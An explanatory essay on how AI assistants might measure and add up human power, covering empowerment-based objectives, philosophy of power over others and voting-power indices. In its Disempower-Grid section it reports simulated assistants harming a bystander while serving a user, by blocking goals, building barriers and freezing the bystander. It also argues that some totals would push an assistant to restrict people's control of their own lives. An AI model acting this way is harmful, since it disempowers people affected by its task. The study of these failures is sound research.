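In general, gains to k other people who start with one bit can't make up for the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting each person in a group of n against gains to all the others therefore requires ξ to be at least log₂ n, which is 10 for about a thousand people and 33 for the world's population. But a small gain in power counts 2^ξ times as much for one person as for another who has one bit more. At ξ = 33 that factor is over eight billion, so in practice the system would consider only the least powerful person.

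The trade-offs at ξ = 1 are milder for people with many options. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham would let a system take one of Ann's many options if it gave at least two more to someone who has as many as she does, or at least five more to someone who has twice as many.

They also consider a robot that divides a resource between two people. It splits the resource equally unless power grows very steeply with the amount a person has. Suppose each person's power in bits is the square of the amount they have. With two units to share, an equal split gives each person 1 bit and P is 0, while giving both units to Ann gives her 4 bits and P is −0.09. The robot would split them equally, though the plain sum is higher if Ann gets everything. With only one unit, an equal split gives each person a quarter of a bit and P is −0.75, while giving the whole unit to one person raises P to −0.58, so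 the robot would do that. Strong inequality aversion can thus still lead to concentration when an equal share is too small to be of much use.

### Where additivity fails

For a single person, P adds up across unrelated situations just as I does. Heitzig and Potham note that they can't demand this when there are several people. To see why, suppose Ann and Ben are involved in two unrelated matters. Ann has 1 bit in the first and Ben has none, so P for that matter is −0.58. In the second matter, P is again −0.58, but there are two ways this could happen:

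- Ben has the bit this time. Overall each person has 1 bit, and P is 0.
- Ann has this bit too. Overall she has 2 bits and Ben has none, and P is −0.32.

We can't calculate the overall total from the two values of −0.58, because inequalities in different parts of life may cancel out or build up. This problem comes from taking the distribution of power into account and is unrelated to people getting in each other's way.

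Interference enters the calculation earlier, through each person's individual power, which depends on a model of what others do. For the lamp that is lit only when two switches differ, Ann and Ben each have −1 bit of power if the model draws their goals independently. The table shows some ways a system could rearrange the wiring, with ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, counting only goals about the final state of the lamps.

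| Arrangement | Ann, in bits | Ben, in bits | Plain sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lamp, lit if the switches differ | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Ben's switch disconnected | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.32 |
| A coin toss decides whose switch counts, after both have set them | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.34 | −0.83 |
| A lamp each | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Both totals reflect the conflict and are highest when each person has a lamp. But if the system could only disconnect one switch or leave the wiring alone, it would disconnect Ben's, even though its objective penalizes inequality, because by this measure his switch was already useless to him.

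Individualism also hides what people could do together. If Ann and Ben share a lamp that needs both switches, each has 0.32 bits of power and P is −0.68. If each instead has a private lamp that fails to light half the time, each person's chances of getting light or darkness are the same, and so is P. But with the shared lamp, they could agree to use their switches together and have light whenever both wanted it, while no agreement would make the private lamps more reliable. The system has no reason to prefer the shared lamp unless its model of their behaviour includes such agreements.

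### A user and a bystander

An assistant that serves only one person avoids the problem of adding up people's power, but may harm others. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduced a set of simulated environments called Disempower-Grid to study this harm, and the paper's latest version extends the experiments. Each environment is a five-by-five grid with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to their own goal square. When either reaches their goal, they earn a point and a new goal appears elsewhere.

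Yang and colleagues trained assistants by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error guided by a score. In some runs the score was the user's empowerment. In others it was based on inferring the user's goal and helping the user reach it. The score never included the bystander's empowerment. After training, Yang and colleagues counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment than it would have had with an assistant that acted at random. They tested 400 random layouts, 100 for each level of capability.

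| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered when the assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when the assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, or freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives was statistically significant only for the two more capable kinds of assistant. Greater capability didn't always raise the rate. For the assistant that maximised empowerment, being able to move any box lowered the rate from 56% to 31%, perhaps because this gave the assistant more ways to help the user without blocking the bystander.

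Yang and colleagues count any fall below the random assistant's level, however small, so a rate near 50% could arise even if the assistant helped the bystander as often as it harmed them. The 96% rate is much stronger evidence, as are the individual cases Yang and colleagues examined. In one layout, an assistant that couldn't pull boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode. In another, it built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it.

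In a third layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no reason to go there. This counts as disempowerment because the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes have freed the bystander. The bystander was no worse off than with no assistant at all, so whether failing to help counts as harm depends on the baseline.

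### Why one assistant froze the bystander

The largest difference in the table appears when the assistant can freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise and removes that noise by freezing the bystander. In the layout they examined, it repeatedly froze the bystander when the bystander tried to move near the user. They suggest that the assistant that maximised empowerment had less reason to do this because its calculations already assumed the bystander would move at random.

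That explanation is incomplete. If a bystander can get in the user's way, random movement lowers the user's empowerment even when the assistant expects it, just as Ben's coin toss made Ann's switch useless. Freezing the bystander somewhere harmless would still help the user. The baseline may also have affected the result, because an assistant that acts at random will sometimes freeze the bystander too, making it easier for a trained assistant to do better. The experiment does show that the objective matters, since both objectives were tested on the same layouts.

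Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when an assistant disempowers a bystander. They call an action a trade-off if, compared with the random assistant, it increases the user's present and future empowerment by at least some amount and reduces the bystander's by at least some amount. Narrowing a passage that only the bystander needs can be a trade-off of this kind. Suppose the trained assistant takes such actions more often than the random one, by a total of m extra times, and each costs the bystander at least d bits. If everything else the assistant does differently gains the bystander at most e bits, then

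bystander's net loss ≥ m × d − e

So the bystander ends up with less whenever m × d is greater than e. With 20 extra trade-offs that cost 0.1 bits each and other gains of at most 1.5 bits, the bystander loses at least half a bit. (The full version counts later actions for less.)

The theorem is almost true by definition, since the bystander loses overall whenever their losses exceed their gains. The proof doesn't use the user's gain, so the result would also hold for actions that hurt both people. The user's gain matters only as a reason to expect that an assistant trained to help the user will choose actions that hurt the bystander, and the theorem doesn't predict how often it will.

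### Adding the bystander's empowerment

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. They used a separate set of 110 layouts where a person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In those 106, training on the sum instead raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less.

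The plain sum therefore helped, at least in these small worlds, but the test favoured it. Yang and colleagues estimated each person's empowerment by how well that person's first move predicted their position three steps later, with everyone else moving at random. Each score measures a person's control over their own position and treats other people's moves as noise. Adding these scores can't double count power, so the test couldn't reveal that problem.

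The user's loss is hard to judge without deciding whom the assistant should serve. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight, and note that there is no correct answer about whom to put first. Equal weights are natural for a robot in a hospital ward, but someone who buys a personal assistant may expect it to favour them. A bystander might reasonably object that they never agreed to have the assistant there. Heitzig and Potham's anonymity axiom would require equal treatment. They also suggest a compromise in which a system helps its current user but may not take actions expected to bring total long-term human power below its present level. Because the limit applies to the total, the bystander could still lose power if others gained enough.

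An assistant maximising a plain sum would also leave a bystander trapped if freeing them lowered the user's power by more than it raised the bystander's. Suppose freeing the bystander raises their power from 0 to 1 bit and lowers the user's from 3 to 1.5. The plain sum falls from 3 to 2.5, but with ξ = 1, P rises from −0.17 to 0.23, so an assistant maximising P would free the bystander. The experiment used only the plain sum, so it is unknown whether a trained system would behave this way.

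### What remains untested

The inequality-averse total doesn't seem to have been tested with more than one person. In the 2025 version's only learning experiment, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot to help one human behind a locked door. In all five runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way, although it had no information about where the human wanted to go. With one person, the formula for P reduces to ξI, so the experiment couldn't test how the system trades one person's power against another's. The 2026 version contains worked examples and proofs, but Heitzig and Potham leave experiments to a companion paper.

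Other recent work doesn't fill the gap. None of the agents in the simulations by Shah and colleagues maximised a total. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) studies one human and one robot, and describes its result as the base case for an extension to several people. According to its survey, existing work on assisting several people either ignores their goals or doesn't measure information. Nobody has yet studied how much a shared course of events reveals about several people's private goals.

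The single-person result gives a reason to be wary of adding up empowerment. In one example, a robot can either let a person reach any of four goals or let them flip seven switches that have nothing to do with those goals. At each of three steps, the person can flip one switch or none, which makes 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The option with the goals allows only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits, even though the person can reach every goal for certain. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore choose the useless switches. With two people, the same error could do more harm, because a robot maximising a plain sum could take away Ben's 3.7 useful bits to give Ann 9 useless ones.

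Goal-attainment power avoids this mistake only if the list of possible goals is sensible. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot could manipulate the choice of list, and with several people the lists also affect who counts as powerless. Suppose Ann and Ben have identical dimmer switches with eight settings. If Ann's list treats each setting as a separate goal and Ben's contains only "bright" and "dim", she has 3 bits of power and he has 1, so a system averse to inequality would favour him. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that goal lists can distort the measure, and suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. That would give everyone the same list, but the result would still depend on how finely the system's model divides the world.

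The simulated people are also much simpler than real ones. Yang and colleagues model a bystander who acts in a fixed way and never learns to avoid the assistant, bargain with the user or complain. They suggest studying bystanders who adapt, and point out that adding up empowerment for many bystanders would require the assistant to know what actions each can take.

The most important gap, which Heitzig and Potham acknowledge, is that they did not investigate people's ability to influence other people's capabilities and power. They think doing so requires both game theory and experiments that allow for human error. Their example of dividing a resource shows why this matters. They suggest that power might grow in proportion to money, because people can pay others to make choices in their favour. But the calculation assumes that Ben's power depends only on his own share. If Ann uses her money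 to hire him, his choices may add to her power, and how much power he has left will depend on the terms.

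## Should power over other people count?

If Ann can hire Ben to do as she wishes, part of her power is the ability to decide what he does. The measures described so far treat this ability like her ability to turn on her own lamp, but many people would give it less weight, leave it out or count it against the total. Theorists of power distinguish *power to*, the ability to bring something about, from *power over*, the ability to determine what another person does, gets or is able to do.

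### One concept or two

The political theorist Peter Morriss starts from "power to" and defines power as the capacity to bring about outcomes. Dahl starts from "power over", which A has over B when A gets B to do something B would not otherwise do. Dowding uses both ideas. He calls the ability to bring about outcomes "outcome power", and the ability to do so by changing other people's incentives "social power".

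Pamela Pansardi argued in 2012 that "power to" and "power over" are two aspects of the same social facts. Suppose Ann can open a bakery. She needs a landlord and customers, and she gets their cooperation by offering rent and bread. So her ability is largely a matter of changing what other people have reason to do. Morriss replied that this shows how much people depend on one another, but doesn't change the concept of an ability. *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* (2017) judges their exchange inconclusive and proposes a position in between.

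Pansardi's argument raises a problem for leaving power over others out of a total. If every ability that needs other people's cooperation is power over them, leaving it out would exclude Ann's bakery as well as any mastery she has over servants. The total would then include little except what she can do alone.

In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh (2023) distinguishes power over people from the ability to overcome their resistance. He defines social power as the capacity to effect outcomes with the assistance of some people and despite the resistance of others, where either group may be empty. He thinks theorists came to see all social power as power over because, like the sociologist Max Weber, they confused power over with the ability to overcome resistance. Power that depends on willing helpers can still be harmful. A prison governor relies on the guards' assistance to control the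 prisoners, and Abizadeh accepts that power with some people can be the basis of power over others.

Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, objects that this definition turns every ability into social power. He drops resistance from the definition and refers instead to "patients", the people the outcome affects. His version is more useful for a power total, because a total that left out only power that people resist would still fully include a master's control over servants who were too frightened or too loyal to object.

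### How one person's power affects another's freedom

Carter shows that power over someone does not by definition reduce that person's freedom. He uses the political scientist Mario Stoppino's classification, in which A exercises power over B by influencing B's will. Pushing someone out of a room is violence, whereas ordering them out at gunpoint is power, because they could still refuse. Such power can still make people less free, because a threat, like the law against protests, removes combinations of actions. The person at gunpoint can't both stay in the room and go for a walk tomorrow.

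Other ways of influencing people have different effects:

| How Ann influences Ben | Usual effect on Ben's freedom |
|---|---|
| She makes a threat that she would carry out | Reduces it |
| She says nothing, but he correctly expects her to punish him | Reduces it |
| She makes a threat that she would not carry out | None |
| She persuades him by argument or emotive advertising | None |
| She offers a reward that she would pay | Increases it |

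A large offer can also be more effective than a small threat. Carter compares a reward of $10,000 for not parking in a certain space with a fine of $10 for parking there. The reward gives more control over what the driver does, and it leaves the driver freer.

People can also lose freedom without anyone having power over them in Stoppino's sense. If the Australian government fenced off the outback, someone in Milan would become unfree to enter it, even if they never thought of going and never heard about the fence. So one person's power over another doesn't measure how much freedom the other has lost. Carter would like to know how the amount of power and the amount of lost freedom are related in general, but he doesn't assume that anyone can measure a person's overall social power.

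It is also debatable whether power has to work through people's intentions. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) defends the view that some people have power because of their place in a social structure, though he acknowledges that this conflicts with strong intuitions. If a landlord's tenants flatter her without being asked, a measure based only on her deliberate acts would miss her power over them.

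### Measures of power over someone

Researchers have nevertheless proposed measures for simpler cases. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, designed an opponent for a dungeon game that has no list of hostile acts to choose from. It looks for moves that raise its own empowerment and lower the player's. It also uses *transfer empowerment*, the largest amount of information that one character's actions can carry into what the other's sensors later detect. In the standard setting, the opponent looks three steps ahead and picks the move with the highest value of

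0.5 × its own empowerment − 0.5 × the player's empowerment + 0.1 × its transfer empowerment

The last term keeps the opponent close to the player, because from far away it might not be able to affect the player at all. A companion would need to stay close for the same reason, and the designers had earlier used a similar method to create companions. Transfer empowerment doesn't distinguish between helping someone, harming them, and merely being noticed by them. If Ben can see from across the street whether the lamp in Ann's window is on, she has 1 bit of transfer empowerment over him, though she has taken nothing from him.

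Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure power over others only by the harm it could do. They wanted to train teams of artificial agents that didn't rely too heavily on any one member. In an assembly line, for example, specialists produce more than people working separately, but one failure stops everybody. Li and Dennis define an agent's power over another as the reward the other would lose if the first acted as harmfully as it could for a single step and then returned to normal.

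They illustrate this with a game where two players each get 3 points if both trust each other. Either could switch to an attack that leaves the other with nothing, so each has a power of 3 over the other. A player who takes a precaution gets 2 points whatever the other does. Li and Dennis score each choice as

reward − λ × power

where λ (lambda) sets how much the agent dislikes being exposed to others. Trusting scores 3 − 3λ and the precaution scores 2, so the precaution is better if λ is above ⅓. In this game, the score is the same as a weighted average:

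(1 − λ) × actual reward + λ × worst reward the other could cause

An agent that maximises it therefore acts as if its partner might turn hostile with probability λ. Li and Dennis prove a more general version of this result for games with several steps. In their experiments, agents trained this way held less power over one another than agents trained for reward alone, and they avoided disaster when one of them misbehaved.

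This measure has an odd consequence for masters and servants, because it compares the worst a person could do with what that person does now. Suppose Ben gets 1 point if his master lets him marry the woman he loves. A kind master who allows it has a power of 1 over him, since the master could still forbid it. A master who decides by tossing a coin has a power of ½. A cruel master who has already forbidden it has none, because he can't make things worse. The full score still ranks the kind master highest if λ is below 1, but it ranks the cruel master highest if λ is above 1.

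Li and Dennis also average over everyone who might do harm. If one person could take 9 points from Ben and nobody else could take any, the average is 9 in a group of two, including Ben, but 1 in a group of ten. They leave the best way of combining these figures to future work. For domination, the largest single figure seems more informative than the average, since a slave is no freer when his master has many harmless neighbours.

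### Ten lives and one master

To see how power over others affects a total, suppose ten people each have one yes-or-no matter in their life, such as whether to marry. In a free society, each person decides their own. Under mastery, one of them decides all ten. Assume that whoever decides a matter is equally likely to want either answer, and that each person's goal specifies an answer to all ten matters, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible goals.

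In the free society, Ann can make sure that her own matter goes as she likes. The other nine people's decisions fit her goal with a probability of (½)⁹, or 1/512. Her goal-attainment power is therefore

log₂ (1,024 × (1/512)^ζ) = 10 − 9ζ

This equals 1 bit from her own matter and 1 − ζ bits from each of the other nine. Under mastery, the master gets 1 bit from every matter and everyone else gets 1 − ζ. Each matter therefore contributes the same amount to the plain sum, whoever decides it:

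1 + 9(1 − ζ)

In both the free society and the society under mastery, the plain sum is ten times this amount, which is 10 bits when ζ = 1 and −80 bits when ζ = 2. As with Steiner's total of freedom, control can pass from one person to another without changing the sum.

This result doesn't depend on double counting. With ζ = 1, the sum is 10 bits, which matches the ten yes-or-no questions that the group settles. The sum is the same regardless of whose questions they are.

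There are at least two ways to make the total favour freedom. One is to count only goals about a person's own matter, so the master gets 1 bit from his own life and nothing from running other people's. Another is to keep goals about all ten matters and use the inequality-averse total described earlier, with ξ = 1. The table also includes a society where rigid custom settles all ten matters in advance, so nobody decides anything.

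| Total, in bits | Free society | One master | Rigid custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, all goals, ζ = 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Plain sum, all goals, ζ = 2 | −80 | −80 | 0 |
| Plain sum, own matter only, ζ = 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain sum, own matter only, ζ = 2 | 10 | −8 | 0 |
| Inequality-averse total, all goals, ζ = 1 | −2.3 | −3.2 | −3.3 |
| Inequality-averse total, all goals, ζ = 2 | −11.3 | −13.2 | −3.3 |

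Both methods rank freedom above mastery, but with ζ = 2 and all goals included, both totals are highest under rigid custom. Each person in the free society has −8 bits, because nine other people make unpredictable decisions about matters that appear in that person's possible goals. Under custom, everyone has 0 bits. An assistant that maximised either total would therefore have a reason to stop people from running their own lives, so that their neighbours could predict them. Counting only goals about a person's own matter removes this reason.

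The inequality-averse total also depends on which goals are listed. Heitzig and Potham require that some goal already holds in every state, and we can meet this requirement by adding one such goal to everyone's list. With ζ = 2, mastery then scores higher than the free society (−3.17 against −3.32), because deciding one matter out of ten adds almost nothing to a person's score, while deciding all ten adds a lot to the master's. If we instead meet the requirement by allowing goals that leave some of the matters open, freedom again scores higher than mastery. Rigid custom still scores highest.

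### Reasons to leave it out

Moral philosophers have had a similar debate about preferences. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about what one gets oneself, from external preferences, which are about what others get. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin argued that counting their preference is a form of double counting, because the swimmers benefit from other people's wishes as well as their own. He was more concerned about prejudice. If racists want a scarce medicine to go to white patients, counting this preference gives Black patients less simply because others think less of them.

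Hart replied in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979) that this isn't double counting, because the admirer of athletes has one preference and it counts once. Ignoring it would give that person less weight than everyone else. Hart seems right about the arithmetic, and his point also applies to the ten lives when ζ = 1, where nothing is counted twice. Dworkin's worry has more force when ζ = 2. Each matter then contributes 1 bit from the person who decides it and −1 bit from each of the nine others, so their lack of control over Ann's marriage counts nine times as much as her control over it.

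Another argument for exclusion comes from the economist John Harsanyi, whose *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* distinguishes people's personal preferences from their moral preferences, which give everyone's interests equal weight. To find out what they prefer morally, people can ask which society they would choose if they had an equal chance of ending up in any position. With ζ = 1, both the free society and mastery offer an average of 1 bit per person, so someone who cared only about expected bits would be indifferent between them. But few people would accept a nine-in-ten chance of servitude for a one-in-ten chance of being the master. This suggests that the first bit, which lets people run their own lives, is worth more to them than the nine that let them run other people's.

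Harsanyi also excludes antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice from the preferences that morality should promote. He thinks that people with such feelings still belong to the moral community, but that the hostile part of their personality should not count. In later work he excluded all external preferences, including kind ones.

It's hard to exclude only malicious power from a total. If the master decides whether Ben marries, he can use this power to please Ben or to hurt him, and which goal is malicious depends on what Ben wants. Heitzig and Potham's system, which ignores what people want, would have to count all of the master's power over Ben's marriage or none of it. They expect that the system would tend not to give people the means to harm others, because it would predict the victims' loss of power. But its choice would depend on the size of that loss compared with other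 people's gains, not on the motive for the harm.

### Reasons to count it

Some power over others is legitimate. Parents decide when small children go to bed, doctors decide who needs intensive care, and health inspectors can close a restaurant. *Conversation analysis and power* describes a common usage in which "power over" means domination. *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below* uses the term more broadly and treats domination and oppression as its harmful kinds. Lukes also came to accept, in the 2005 edition of *Power: A Radical View*, that power over people can benefit them.

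An assistant that leaves such power out of the total might still preserve it. A locked garden gate takes a choice away from a toddler, but a toddler who runs into the road may lose every later choice. A total that covers a long enough period could favour the gate because it protects the child's future power, even if the parent's control over the child counts for nothing. Similarly, the inspector's authority protects the diners' power. Protecting other people's power seems a better justification for such authority than the power it gives parents and officials. It also limits the authority, because the justification for the locked gate ends when the child can cross the road safely.

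But some legitimate power is hard to justify in this way. Parents have some claim to pass on their language or religion, even if another upbringing would leave the child with slightly more options. Citizens vote on matters that mostly concern other people, such as schools they will never use. If we count only power over one's own life, a childless voter who loses the right to vote on schools has no less power than before.

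It's also hard to say what belongs to a person's own life. Harsanyi points out in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that people want other people's love and respect, and that parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want them to be happy. If we left out every goal that concerns somebody else, we would leave out much of what people care about most. We could keep these goals and exclude only control over other people's decisions, but we would still need to settle whose decision something is. If Ann plays the trumpet at midnight and Ben lives next door, the decision about the noise could be seen as hers or his. A total that excludes power over others gives the bit to Ann in the first case and to Ben in the second, although the physical situation is the same.

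What counts as power over others is a question about people's rights. Lukes and Haglund ask whether people who disagree about the legitimacy of power can at least agree on who has it. If the total excludes power over others, they often can't. For example, two people who disagree about whether parents may choose a child's religion would get different totals for the same family.

Carter argues that if republicans define freedom as the absence of certain kinds of power, they can't then give freedom as a reason for limiting those kinds of power. Similarly, if a designer excludes the master's power from the total because mastery is wrong, the low total is no evidence that mastery is wrong. This matters less if the total is only meant to guide a machine, but the designer then needs another basis for judging that mastery is wrong.

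### Four ways to count

The options so far come down to four rules:

- *Count it.* Add up everyone's power, including power over others.
- *Exclude it.* Add up only people's power over their own lives.
- *Subtract it.* Add up all power, then take away 1 bit for every matter that someone other than the person concerned could decide.
- *Count it with diminishing weight.* Use the inequality-averse total with ξ = 1 and include all power.

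Two more societies help distinguish these rules. In one, a kind master could decide all ten matters but always does what each person asks. In the other, everyone decides their neighbour's matter instead of their own. The figures use ζ = 1.

| Rule | Free society | One master | Kind master | Everyone runs a neighbour's life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Exclude it | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
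| Subtract it | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Diminishing weight | −2.3 | −3.2 | −2.3 | −2.3 |

Counting everything equally is the simplest rule, but it gives all of these societies the same total. It would be reasonable if we only wanted to know how many decisions people make altogether.

Diminishing weight penalises the ordinary master, but only because he has so much more power than the others. It gives the same score to a free society and to one where people run their neighbours' lives, since everyone has 1 bit in both. It can even favour giving people power over others. Suppose Ann decides three matters in her own life, while Ben decides one in his and chance settles the rest. Their total is 0.68. If an assistant lets Ben, instead of Ann, decide whom she may visit, each has 2 bits and the total rises to 1. An assistant maximising this total, with no other way to help Ben, would therefore make up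 for his bad luck by giving him control over part of Ann's life.

Exclusion gets this case right, because Ann would lose a bit and Ben would gain nothing. But according to republicans, it wrongly gives the kind master's household the same score as a free society. The servants always get their way, so a model that predicts the master's behaviour correctly gives each of them 1 bit. Exclusion also doesn't count the childless voter's loss.

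Subtraction is the only one of the four rules that detects the kind master's power. For the ordinary master, it gives the same total as exclusion, because the bit he gains from each servant's matter cancels the bit the rule subtracts. But subtraction counts all dependence against the total, even when people have good reason to depend on someone. A surgeon has power over a patient under anaesthetic, so a total that subtracts this power could favour leaving the patient untreated. For the same reason, Li and Dennis's agents would give up the more productive assembly line if λ were high enough. Subtraction also penalises parents for being able to look after their children, unless the designer makes an exception for them.

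We can combine the rules by counting only people's power over their own lives and then applying diminishing weight. The free society then scores −2.3, the ordinary master's household −3.2 and the society of neighbours −3.3, and Ben no longer gains from deciding whom Ann may visit. This seems the best of the simple options, especially with ζ = 2, where including goals about other people's lives makes rigid custom look better than freedom. But the kind master's household still scores the same as a free society, and someone still has to decide whether the trumpet at midnight counts as part of Ann's life or Ben's.

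## How do power totals score vetoes, checks and balances?

In the example of the ten lives, a single person decided each matter. For important matters, constitutions often require several people or bodies to agree. In the United States, for example, a bill has to pass both houses of Congress, and the president can veto it. Such checks make it harder to impose one's will on others, but also harder to get anything done. Carter notes that liberals defend limited government and the separation of powers as ways of protecting freedom. The plain sum of voting power, however, counts against that defence.

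### Three rules for three voters

Ann, Ben and Carol could decide on proposals by majority vote, let Ann decide alone, or require unanimity, which gives each of them a veto. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure ψ is the chance that a person's vote changes the outcome when everyone else votes by coin toss. It is ½ for each person under majority rule and ¼ for each under unanimity. If Ann is a dictator, it is 1 for her and 0 for the others. The sums are 1.5 for majority rule, 1 for dictatorship and 0.75 for unanimity, so the plain sum ranks dictatorship above a rule that gives everyone a veto.

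The two extremes are the same for any larger number of voters. Ruff and Pukelsheim (2010), in *A probabilistic synopsis of binary decision rules*, prove that no rule has a higher sum than majority rule or a lower one than unanimity. To see why, count the combinations of votes that pass a proposal with Ann voting yes, and subtract those that pass it with Ann voting no. Anything that passes without her support would also pass with it, so what remains is the number of combinations where her yes vote is essential. Doing this for all n voters gives

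Σ ψ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ (yes votes − no votes)

where the sum on the right covers every combination that passes. A combination raises the total if more people vote yes than no, and lowers it if more vote no. The total is therefore highest when a proposal passes if and only if it has more yes votes than no votes.

With three voters, majority rule passes one combination of votes with a margin of 3 and three with a margin of 1, so the total is 6/4, or 1.5. If Ann is dictator, the proposal that only she supports passes with a margin of −1, and the one that only Ben and Carol support, which has a margin of 1, fails. The total falls to 4/4, or 1. Unanimity passes only the combination with a margin of 3, so its total is 3/4.

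With n voters, the sum of their power is n/2ⁿ⁻¹ under unanimity and approaches √(2n/π) under majority rule as n grows. With 15 voters, the sum is 3.14 under majority rule, 0.0009 under unanimity, and still 1 under a dictatorship.

This ranking reflects how often the outcome matches what most people want. In *Minimizing the mean majority deficit*, Felsenthal and Machover (1999) define the deficit as the size of the majority minus the number of people who agree with the outcome. They show that minimizing the average deficit is equivalent to maximizing the sum of voting power. Ann as dictator overrules the other two in a quarter of all votes. Under unanimity, a lone objector defeats two supporters in three-eighths of them. The sum treats both kinds of disappointment as equally bad, so unanimity scores lower because it produces more of them.

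The three rules rank in the same order when people tend to have similar opinions. In the model behind the Shapley–Shubik index, every possible number of yes votes is equally likely. On average, the number of people who get their way exceeds the number who don't by 2 under majority rule, 1.67 under a dictator and 1.5 under unanimity. The figure for a dictator is higher than before because the others now tend to agree with her.

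Other totals described earlier rank the rules differently. The Shapley–Shubik scores add up to 1 under all three. Total guaranteed power is 1 bit under dictatorship and zero under the other two rules. The recursive measure gives 2 for majority rule, 1.25 for unanimity and 1 for dictatorship. Unanimity scores higher than dictatorship on this measure because all three voters get full credit whenever they pass something together.

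### Preventing, initiating and acting

The sociologist James Coleman treated the power to stop things separately from the power to get them done. In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), he analysed three quantities, which are best known in the form he published in 1971. As before, everyone votes by coin toss.

- A voter's *power to prevent action* is the chance that they could have stopped a proposal by switching their vote, given that it passed.
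- A voter's *power to initiate action* is the chance that they could have passed a proposal by switching, given that it failed.
- A body's *power to act* is the chance that a proposal passes.

The next table adds a fourth rule, under which one yes vote is enough to pass a proposal.

| | Majority | Dictator | Unanimity | One yes is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of ψ | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
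| Sum of powers to prevent | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 0.43 |
| Sum of powers to initiate | 1.5 | 1 | 0.43 | 3 |
| The body's power to act | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 7/8 |

Unanimity now ranks first if we add up powers to prevent, but last of the original three if we add up powers to initiate. The sum of ψ is the same for a group where anyone can stop a law and for one where anyone can impose a law on everybody else, though few people would consider these equally good constitutions.

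Felsenthal and Machover show how the quantities fit together. If A is the body's power to act, then

ψ = (power to prevent) × A + (power to initiate) × (1 − A)

Under unanimity this is 1 × 1/8 + 1/7 × 7/8 = 1/4. Ann can stop any proposal, but this power gets a weight of only one-eighth, because the others usually stop it anyway. Felsenthal and Machover find it puzzling that Coleman never combined his two measures in this way. For years, many theorists thought he had merely repeated Banzhaf's work, because dividing either measure by its total gives the same shares as the Banzhaf index. But these shares, like the Shapley–Shubik scores, are the same under majority rule and unanimity, so they don't show the difference Coleman was interested in.

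Adding up powers to prevent isn't a good alternative to adding up ψ, though. Under unanimity, the three voters' powers add up to 3 because each could have stopped the same proposal, which is double counting. The sum also doesn't measure whether the group can do anything. Ten people who all have vetoes score 10, though only one proposal in 1,024 would pass. A constitution designed to maximise this sum would give everybody a veto over everything.

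### The UN Security Council

The United Nations Security Council combines both kinds of rule. A resolution on a substantive matter needs nine votes from the fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Ignoring abstentions, Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, represents this as a weighted vote where each permanent member has 7 votes, each of the ten elected members has 1, and a resolution needs 39. The five permanent members have 35 votes, so they need four elected members to pass a resolution. If one permanent member votes against it, the other fourteen members have only 38 votes.

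A UN Security Council resolution passes if all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected members vote for it. This happens in 848 of the 32,768 possible combinations of votes, so the Council's power to act, which is the share of combinations that pass a resolution, is about 2.6%.

| | Each permanent member | Each elected member | Sum for all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to prevent | 1 | 0.10 | 5.99 |
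| Power to initiate | 0.027 | 0.003 | 0.16 |
| ψ | 0.052 | 0.005 | 0.31 |

An elected member can stop a resolution only if exactly three of the other nine elected members support it, which is true of 84 of the 848 combinations of votes that pass a resolution. Adding up ψ across all members gives the Council about a tenth of the total it would have under simple majority voting. Letting a single country decide everything would more than triple the Council's current total.

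In 1965 the UN Security Council grew from 11 members to 15 when it gained four elected seats. Coleman judged that the original rules had nearly immobilised it and that the enlargement weakened it further. *Squaring the Circle?* (Hosli and colleagues, 2011) reports that its power to act fell from 2.78% to 2.59%. Yet the sum of ψ rose slightly, from 0.308 to 0.310, mostly because there were more members to count. A plain sum can therefore rise when a body becomes less able to act.

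The model leaves out some important features of the Council, including how it treats abstentions. Felsenthal and Machover complain that nearly everyone who studied the Council's voting power got this rule wrong. A permanent member who abstains doesn't block a resolution, so nine elected members could in principle pass one while all five permanent members abstained. Permanent members can still block a resolution by voting no, but the 2.6% understates how easily the Council can act.

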